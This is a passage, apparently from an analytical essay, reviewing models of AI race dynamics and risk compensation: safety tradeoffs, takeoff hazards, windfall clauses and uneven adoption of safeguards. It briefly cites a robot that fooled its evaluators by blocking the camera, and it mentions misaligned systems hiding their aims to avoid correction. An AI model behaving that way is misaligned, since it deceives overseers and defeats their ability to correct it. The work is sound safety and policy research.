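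| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, safety costs half as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, safety costs half as much | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI research of 2013 was close to the case of total ignorance, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare their models on the same benchmarks every few weeks know much more. Extra teams usually add danger, but they make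 the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The last two rows show how much technical progress could reduce the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe. Research that halves the speed a team must give up for each unit of safety therefore has the same effect as doubling μ. When teams know every team's capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points with two teams but only 16 with five. Even a method that cut the speed given up for safety by nine tenths would leave a 22% chance of disaster with five teams.

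More reliable methods help less. If a team that takes every precaution still succeeds only 90% of the time, the value of winning and the value of losing to a careful rival fall by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same precautions as they would with a perfect method. In the race between two teams that know both capabilities, the winner's average safety level is one third. Perfecting the method would therefore raise the chance of a safe outcome only from 30% to 33%, which matches the small gain in the example of the three developers.

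Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change μ much, since it depends largely on the technology. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where taking risks adds little speed. This resembles Christiano's advice to advance the algorithms that are already easy to align.

Changing developers' incentives can reduce risk as much as making safety less burdensome. When teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster depends on μ divided by enmity, e, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the burden of safety. Bova and colleagues examine one way to reduce enmity, a *windfall clause* under which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies promise two thirds of the prize and value the donated money halfway between winning it and a disaster, effective enmity falls by half under their formula. They find that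 companies would often gain by signing, because a less intense race is less likely to end in a disaster that leaves no prize for anyone. It is less certain that the winner would pay, since it might have become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Competition for a limited budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, start from different assumptions and reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

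Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her reasoning matches Tan's. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the same reasoning explains why company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on development, because rules that bind every company would relieve the pressure on each. The calls may instead be mostly for show, and the model can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

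Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, extra resources can reduce the chance of doom because firms put part of them into safety, but above it they increase the danger. This may matter for the alignment tax, because a safety method that needs fewer resources also frees some up, and a company in a crowded market might use them to move faster.

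### A race in which safety research needs time

None of these models has much to say about how long a race lasts, which matters because safety researchers can learn more in five years than in one. Gan follows companies through a *takeoff period*. It begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Three equations connect its choices to the danger:

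Growth of capability: dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

Growth of safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Hazard: λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. K is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of progress. But φ(F) grows tenfold during the takeoff period because better AI speeds up research.

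Safety knowledge, S, grows at a rate that depends on the productivity of safety research, σ, and the share of computing power spent on it, s. At the starting share of 5%, half of the learning requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet. Its two parts are h(F), the danger of using a system with capability F, and k(F), the danger of training a stronger system whose properties are unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

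In this model, going slower means that researchers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but also that the world spends more months exposed to the systems at that level. If safety research achieved nothing (σ = 0), delay would only add exposure, so neither racing companies nor a cooperating industry would slow down.

Each company loses everything in a catastrophe, whichever company causes it. If there is no catastrophe, all the companies keep some value and one wins an additional prize. Being a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

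A company that delays one more month would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. With three companies, its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the *cumulative hazard* (the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period) by at least 0.083. If a common rule made all three wait together, nobody's odds of winning would change, and a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The companies would therefore want a rule that imposed many delays each would refuse alone.

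This difference has a huge effect on how fast they go:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
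| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the research share that would maximize the three companies' total payoff. That share is 0.06% of computing power, which is almost a pause, although computing power grows so fast that the companies still finish in under six years. Few governments would find such a rule easy to impose. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is a better guide to what regulation might achieve, and it lowers the risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69. All these figures assume that the rule binds every company. A company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction.

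### What the numbers rest on

Gan took several inputs from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example assumes three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed, a 75% chance of an AI takeover at that speed and a 40% chance under strict regulation. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about them. Gan likewise presents the results as a scenario, so the 75% is an assumption and is not evidence that the real danger is that high.

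Gan also assumed the strength of the contest, by supposing that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then working out how much a head start would have to matter for them to choose that share. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this fast or that a head start is worth so much, but it can show that the hazard externality would not be enough to explain such a race. Companies that ignored two thirds of the danger but had no prize to win would slow down whenever a month's delay cut the cumulative hazard by more than 0.0075. At the assumed speed, a month's delay by all three companies would cut it by 0.083.

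If the prize went to a company chosen by lottery, the three companies would spend only 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research added, they would spend 3.1%, and the chance would fall to 33%. These reductions, of 63 and 42 points, add up to more than the 69 points that a common rule saves, because the contest and the externality reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger behaves as if every advantage of speed were three times as large. The contest accounts for 91% of the 69 points if it is removed first, 39% if the externality is removed first, and 65% on average. Removing either one would eliminate most of the extra danger.

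If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, and the externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would push companies past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These are lower than the model's figures partly because they don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Still, a reader who believes them should put little weight on the 91% figure for the contest.

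### More safety work without a limit on speed

So far every company has spent 5% of its computing power on safety. Gan also calculated what would happen if all three had to spend more but could still choose their own speed:

| Required safety share | Capability research by racing companies | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
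| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In a race, five times as much safety research saves 21 points, which is a large benefit. The industry would gain about as much from having two racing companies instead of three, and more than three times as much from a common rule on speed with no change in safety spending.

Part of the reason is that safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times the computing power speeds up researchers' learning by only about 62%. The companies also respond by racing harder. If they had kept using half their computing power for capability research, the risk would have been roughly 46%, judging by other figures in the paper, so racing harder adds about 8 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from how fast they were already racing.

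The model probably exaggerates the response. At a safety share of 25%, the companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because serving customers earns them nothing in the model, an omission Gan acknowledges. A real company would have to keep selling its products to pay for its computers.

The AI Futures Project suggests combining a 25% minimum for safety with a 70% minimum for outside customers, which would leave 5% for capability research. By Gan's figures, limiting every company's capability research to 5% would reduce the risk to 40% even if safety spending stayed the same, and the additional safety research would reduce it further. The combination does better than the safety requirement alone because it limits speed. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 has no such limit.

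Technical progress could also make each unit of safety research more productive. The following figures keep the safety share at 5%:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept the original speed | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the original | 85.7% | 89.1% | 7.4% |
| Original | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| One and a half times the original | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
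| Twice the original | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

When safety work becomes more productive, racing companies speed up and lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, but they still end up considerably safer. Doubling productivity lowers the risk by 31 points if they race and by only about 2 if they follow a common rule. If safety were willingness multiplied by ability, the gain would be larger under the common rule. In Gan's model, willing developers have already used the extra years to remove most of the danger, so better methods have less left to remove.

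That makes technical progress more valuable in a race, but not a full replacement for coordination. Companies that race with doubly productive safety research still face a 44% risk, against 5.8% for companies that follow a common rule with the original methods. The common rule doesn't reduce risk at all if safety research achieves nothing. It reduces risk by 82 percentage points when research is three quarters as productive as the original, 69 at the original level and about 40 at double. Delay therefore helps only if there is some technical progress, and beyond that point the two partly substitute for each other. Even very fast safety research might not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as companies can develop AI.

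## When safer methods lead developers to take more risk

When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, racing companies speed up, which cancels roughly 30% of the benefit. This is an example of *risk compensation*, taking more risk because something has become safer. Compensation can cancel some or all of a safety improvement, and in some models it outweighs the improvement, so better methods make a catastrophe more likely. Risk compensation can happen without a race, because a developer with no rivals still chooses how powerful a system to build and how widely to release it.

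### What drivers did when cars became safer

The best-known evidence comes from American car safety standards introduced in 1968, which covered features such as seat belts. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. His critic Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes him as concluding that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit to the people inside. If that is right, drivers gained faster journeys while pedestrians and others bore much of the added danger. An AI developer that took more risk would also impose most of it on other people.

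Several later studies found less compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but its effect was much smaller than the protection from the safety devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests of car safety policies found some compensation. Those tests mainly used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers who took more risks were the ones with safer cars.

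Motor racing allows a better test because researchers can follow the same kind of car and driver from race to race. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. According to a summary on the racing site Jayski, *Will NASCAR's Increased Safety Efforts Increase Accidents?* (2007), they found that drivers had more accidents as their cars became safer, but total injuries still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so drivers there may have cancelled the entire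 benefit by taking more risk.

Studies of mask-wearing during the pandemic had equally mixed results. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to show that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home, and went to restaurants more, after their state or county ordered them to wear masks. The study could not determine whether transmission increased overall. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* found no sign of compensation, while *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found compensation that was "at best partial".

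The disagreement may arise because some people compensate for safety measures more than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review by Hedlund (2000), which found that compensation depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how well they think it works, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they have over the situation. AI companies score highly on all four, because they test safety methods themselves, earn money from more capable systems and decide what to release. They therefore resemble racing drivers more than ordinary motorists, although this is an analogy that nobody has tested on AI companies.

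### One developer deciding how far to go

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell asks what a single rational developer would do. Outside researchers first carry out an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the chance of survival is

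P = exp(−C/S)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. Survival is certain if the developer builds nothing (C = 0). The chance of survival falls to 37% when C equals S and to 14% when C is twice S. More safety work therefore makes any given system safer.

Trammell sets the developer's utility at 0 if there is a catastrophe and at C + k if everyone survives. He measures capability in units that each add one unit of utility. The constant k is the value of life without AI compared with catastrophe, so a developer that is content with the world as it is has a large k. Its expected utility is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of surviving:

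U = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit added and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

C = S − k

If S is less than k, even the first bit of capability costs more than it is worth and the developer builds nothing. Otherwise, substituting this choice into the first formula gives

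P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then exp(−1), or about 0.37, whatever S is. Doubling the safety work leads the developer to build a system that is twice as capable, which exactly offsets the reduction in risk.

If k is 1, the result is worse, because raising S lowers the chance of survival. With S at 1, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. With S at 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. With S at 4, it chooses 3, and the chance falls to 0.47. If it had kept capability at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would have increased the chance from 0.61 to 0.78. But doubling S halves the danger of each extra unit of capability, so the developer adds capability until C + k doubles from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3.

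A developer that values the existing world has a reason to take less risk, but that reason weakens as the possible prize grows. As S becomes very large, k hardly matters and survival approaches 0.37. In this version of the model, safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would rather die in a catastrophe than live without AI.

The developer is making good use of the research by its own standards, not acting from stupidity or malice. Its expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy on carrots for a shopper who also likes potatoes, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, and whether she also buys more potatoes depends on how readily she would swap one for the other.

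A commenter objected that some useful AI poses no existential threat, while under the formula any positive amount of capability is dangerous. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still harmless. He also tried a formula in which risk rises very slowly at first, P = 1 − C²/S. With k at 0, the developer again cancels every safety improvement, and survival stays at two thirds. The 37% survival rate is therefore specific to the original formula, but full compensation also occurs under this one.

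The model includes only one kind of developer response. A real developer might also do less safety work of its own because outsiders had already done it, which would cancel more of the benefit.

### Why a limit on capability matters

So far the developer could always gain more by building something more capable. But at any given time there is a limit to what a system can do for its owner, even if safety is no concern, because the technology only goes so far and bigger systems cost more. Suppose the developer can choose a capability of at most 3, and k is still 1:

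| Safety work, S | Capability with no limit | Survival with no limit | Capability with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

Up to S = 4, the limit makes no difference. Beyond that, it keeps the developer from going as far as it would like, so all additional safety work goes toward survival. The chance of survival therefore falls at first and then rises slowly. Getting back to the 61% chance at S = 2 takes three times that much safety work, and reaching 95% takes an S of about 59.

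Aviation probably followed this pattern. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased deaths by making flying popular. Once planes were in wide use, further safety improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness when flying as fast and carelessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. A NASCAR driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, which may be why racing drivers seem to respond to safety improvements by taking on more extra risk than ordinary drivers do.

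The sudden change at S = 4 is unrealistic, as Trammell acknowledges. Near the limit, a developer would have to add a great deal of ordinary capability and danger for a tiny gain in utility. It would probably stop slightly short, and each safety improvement would then lead it to go a little further. The effect of safety work depends on how far the developer's choice is from the one it would make if safety were guaranteed. Safety work may be useless or harmful if that distance is large, but it achieves most of its intended benefit if the distance is small.

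This also explains why compensation was only partial in Gan's model. Every company in that model is aiming for the same level of AI and chooses only how quickly to reach it, whereas Trammell's developer can respond to better methods by building more powerful AI.

### The dangerous valley

A lower chance of survival can be worth accepting. People who fly accept a small chance of dying in order to travel, and society might accept some danger from AI to get its benefits, including protection against other dangers. The risk is not worth accepting if the developer gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger.

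*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a *dangerous valley* between very bad and very good alignment. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because the developer would suffer in the catastrophe too. If it is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and society is mostly safe. In the valley, the danger is low enough for deployment to be in the developer's interest but too high for it to be in society's. Alignment work that moves a very badly aligned system into the valley, and no further, leaves the world worse off.

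Trammell's numbers can show how wide the valley might be. Suppose the limit on capability is 3 and k is 1 for everyone, but everyone else gets only a quarter as much from each unit of capability as the developer does. When S is 1 and the developer builds nothing, everyone else's expected utility is 1. It falls to 0.76 when S is 2, recovers to 0.83 when S is 4 and passes its original level only when S is about 5.4. If everyone else got as much from AI as the developer did, there would be no valley.

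One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that values differ this much. He thought that company leaders and outside safety researchers weigh capability against safety in similar ways, and mostly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell thought that people who care mainly about the next few decades are more likely to work on capabilities, but he agreed that disagreement about the facts might matter more.

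Mistakes can also create a valley. If the developer in the example believes researchers have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. When S is 1, it builds a system with a capability of 1 when it should have built nothing, and the chance of survival is 0.37 instead of 1. When S is 2, the chance is 0.22. This kind of constant exaggeration makes every outcome more dangerous without changing whether further safety work helps. The developer compensates more if it exaggerates the effect of each *additional* piece of work.

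Such mistakes are easy to make with alignment, because a method can improve how a system looks without improving how it behaves. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the object.

Regulators and the public can also enter the valley if a partial solution leads them to allow a system they would otherwise have opposed. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a deployment, agreements to share enormous profits, and better security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model. These measures bring the decision to deploy closer to society's interest or reduce the number of developers that can make it alone. They stop partial progress on alignment from doing harm, though they don't improve alignment itself.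 Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable. In their rough ranking of four ways it could backfire, ordered by expected harm, they put the valley third.

### When companies compete for customers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade a safety improvement for better performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a *safety-performance tradeoff model* in which companies can accept more risk to get a more capable system. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into an interactive web app, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. In it, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method. Several years later, the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

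The method makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also makes it less dangerous to pursue more performance. A company that kept its old performance would get the full safety benefit but might lose to a rival that built a more powerful system. So each company builds a more powerful system, and the added risk can cancel the entire safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation thinks that taking more risk in response to safety technologies usually reduces their benefit without eliminating it, as with seat belts, but that competition makes this effect worse.

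Companies cannot keep raising performance forever, because further gains eventually become too expensive. Modeling Cooperation calls this point the *performance boundary*, and it works like the limit on capability in Trammell's model. Companies at the boundary cannot respond to a safety improvement by raising performance, so the improvement reduces risk. In one example from the app, total safety does not rise until safety advances have made aligning a system cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary. A safety improvement may therefore have to be large to reduce risk at all. If safety research also helped companies invent more capable systems, the boundary could move, and companies could continue to offset some of the safety gains.

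In this model, a safety improvement can increase total risk, but only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines which company wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely to apply in practice. For companies, the more plausible worry from this model is therefore that safety research achieves less than it should, which is much less serious than doing harm.

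The model implies that safety research helps most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies already take as much risk as they can. The simple formula of willingness multiplied by ability predicts the opposite. Which prediction holds depends on what the new method costs. A careless company will use a method that costs almost nothing, and it has no restraint left to abandon in response. If the method costs more than the company is willing to pay, the company ignores it and nobody benefits.

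Rules that require safety measures without limiting performance may have the same weakness. The White House accord, for example, commits its signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but that each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

### When states race for an advantage

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which safety research increases total risk under some conditions. Two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's technical knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising a level in every period. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so two patient states would eventually avoid the danger altogether.

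Until then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is the level of enmity.

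In the paper's low-enmity example, e is 0.3 and each attempt to deploy the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If two states are both at level 2 and the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, that risk is high enough for both to settle for the weaker version, provided each expects the other to do so. The paper's assumptions then imply about a 9% chance that their race ends in disaster.

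Now suppose safety researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 22% to 19%. Each state can then do better by switching to that version, even if its rival stays with the weaker one. Both switch, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 20%. The researchers would have to reduce the danger of the powerful version to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start.

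Something similar happens when one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful versions have more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can wait until the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys its weaker version. Below 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Total risk jumps each time the chance of disaster falls past one of these thresholds, and further improvements reliably reduce it only below 17%.

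Enmity shifts the thresholds. Bitter rivals will deploy a very dangerous technology to avoid losing, so making it safer reduces their caution less. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce risk when enmity is high and more likely to backfire when it is low. In their model, though, more enmity never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the states have settled on the least dangerous stable arrangement, but they might not have. When the powerful version carries a 22% risk, it is also stable for both states to deploy it, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. They would then face a 23% chance of disaster, and cutting the powerful version's risk from 22% to 19% would lower that to 20%. Safety research therefore backfires only if the states were already holding back.

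Stafford and colleagues thought modest safety progress might persuade governments that fully autonomous weapons were ready while they were still dangerous. Major powers had refrained from fielding such weapons for fear of accidents and escalation. The example is weaker evidence about companies building general-purpose AI, because they deploy new systems all the time.

### How much restraint there is to lose

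In all these models, developers respond to safer methods by taking more risk only if they were previously holding back for the sake of safety. The first commenter on Trammell's post objected mainly that he did not think anyone was holding back much. He thought it plausible that the world would go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, safety research would reduce the danger without making developers more reckless.

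Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time, since AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but he expected this to change. If a future system offers something close to utopia but carries a large risk of catastrophe, a developer might stop well short of what it could build, and safety work could then lead it to go much further. His argument requires the developer to recognize the danger, because a developer that raced ahead after seeing none would have no restraint to relax, however great the danger was.

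The commenter accepted that early safety work could do harm if everyone later became cautious, but replied that much technical safety work also shows people how dangerous AI is. It may therefore strengthen the restraint that risk compensation would weaken. Trammell's formulas omit this because S's only effect in them is to make the system safer.

Compensation also takes time. Drivers need years to notice that their cars have become safer, change their habits and press for higher speed limits. Until they respond, they get the full benefit of the improvement. This delay matters more for AI than for cars if the danger is concentrated in a short period. A safety method that arrives shortly before the first superintelligence might protect people before anyone has time to build something more dangerous in response. If the method arrived ten years earlier, developers would have plenty of time to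 adjust their plans.

AI companies may adjust faster than drivers. Drivers find out that a car is safer when people survive accidents in it, while a company can test a new safeguard before deciding what to release. If a company releases any system whose measured risk is below a fixed level, a better safeguard immediately allows it to release a more capable system, and the measured risk stays near the limit.

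### Attempts to measure the effect in AI

Nobody appears to have measured how much more risk AI developers take when methods become safer. Trammell suggests RLHF as a possible case, because it made models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Whether RLHF also helped create those capabilities is a separate question. The effect on release decisions is hard to isolate because companies had many other reasons to release better models, and no one can observe what they would have released without RLHF. The delay between a safety improvement and developers' response makes it even harder.

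*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest thing to a measurement. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

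The researchers varied only the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who chose unsafe development every time. Lowering this maximum has the same effect as a safety improvement because it makes the same behaviour less dangerous. Players behaved almost identically when the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%. Those facing the lower maximum did not compensate by choosing unsafe development more often, so they kept the full benefit of the reduction.

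The contrast with the 10% group was larger, and players in that group tended to take more risks. From the second round onwards, however, the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the opponent's last move and who was ahead. The opponent's behaviour had a clearer effect, as seeing an opponent choose unsafe development nearly doubled the odds of doing the same in the most detailed versions of the analysis, which covered 338 players. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are suggestive and need to be confirmed by another experiment.

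If AI companies behave like these players, a safety advance will not change how recklessly they race unless it makes the danger very small, and their rivals' actions will influence them more. But in the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The players also made quick decisions about small sums, while a company can spend months working out how much capability a new safeguard would let it release.

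## When only the more cautious developers adopt safeguards

The models of risk compensation mostly assume that every developer can use a new safety method and will respond to it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* instead argues that if only careful developers use the method, technical research could make a catastrophe more likely.

### How a safeguard could hand the lead to a reckless developer

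The argument has four premises. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt more outside safety methods than reckless ones do. These methods slow them down, because testing uses computing power and a failed test can mean retraining a model. Companies with more capable AI improve faster because they attract more investment and their models are better at research, so a small gap keeps growing. Finally, a reckless company is more likely to cause a catastrophe, because it releases models with weaker protections and relies on them internally without good evidence that they are aligned.

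The post compares three futures. If both safety research and policy are weak, cautious companies do only a little more checking than their rivals and stay close enough that a breakthrough could put them ahead. If research is strong and policy is weak, which the post considers the status quo, each new safeguard that researchers show to be necessary puts cautious companies further behind. If both are strong, every company has to meet the same standards. The post recommends moving money and people into advocacy, ideally without cutting research, because the best of these futures needs both.

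The premises imply that a safeguard can make a cautious developer lose its position, but not that this loss outweighs the protection. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the cautious one is first and 60% if the reckless one is, so the overall risk is 45%. A new safeguard halves the cautious developer's risk to 15%, and the reckless developer ignores it. If the safeguard doesn't slow the cautious developer, the overall risk falls to 37.5%. If it does, the overall risk rises above 45% only if the cautious developer's chance of being first drops below one third.

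In general, the safeguard does harm if

p′/p < (r − c)/(r − c′)

Here p and p′ are the cautious developer's chances of being first before and after it adopts the safeguard, c and c′ are its risks before and after, and r is the reckless developer's risk. In the example, the right-hand side is two thirds, so the cautious developer can lose up to a third of its chance of being first before the safeguard backfires. This limit shrinks as the reckless developer's risk rises. It would be three quarters if that risk were 35% and a fifth if it were 90%.

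How much delay this allows depends on how much a head start affects the odds of winning the race. In Gan's model, each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning the market against a rival by about 8%. If the odds of being first changed at the same rate, the safeguard in the example would have to delay the cautious developer by more than nine months to do harm. But if the developer were certain to win with a lead of one month, a delay of five weeks would be enough to lose the race.

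### Where the argument can fail

The post says its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. It acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite differing on safety, which suggests that safeguards have not set companies back much so far. Its main example of caution hurting a company is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but that followed a contract dispute and had nothing to do with adopting a new technical method. A safeguard like Anthropic's later classifiers, which add about 1% to computing costs, would hardly affect a company's place in a race. The post accepts that cheaper testing could remove the problem, unless investors avoid careful companies anyway because they think the money spent on safety is wasted.

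Careful companies might even gain an advantage. Businesses may prefer a supplier that protects their data, and a reckless company may suffer a failure that forces it to undo months of work. The post argues that data leaks have little to do with extinction, and that a misaligned system might hide its aims to avoid being corrected. It also questions whether investors reward safety, because if they did, they would fund more safety research and press for stricter rules. These arguments are reasonable when misalignment is hidden, but they don't show that companies lose much by being careful.

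The assumption that adoption is uneven matters at least as much. If the reckless developer in the example used enough of the new method to lower its own risk from 60% to 50%, the cautious developer's chance of being first could fall from 50% to about 14% before the overall risk rose. According to the post, financial pressure makes such partial adoption unlikely. This claim is more plausible for a method that delays every release than for one that a company can add in an afternoon.

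The argument is strongest for safeguards that are burdensome enough to slow a company down and that reckless rivals refuse to adopt at all. It is a much weaker case against technical research in general, because some of that research makes safeguards less burdensome.

### One company's restraint compared with a common rule

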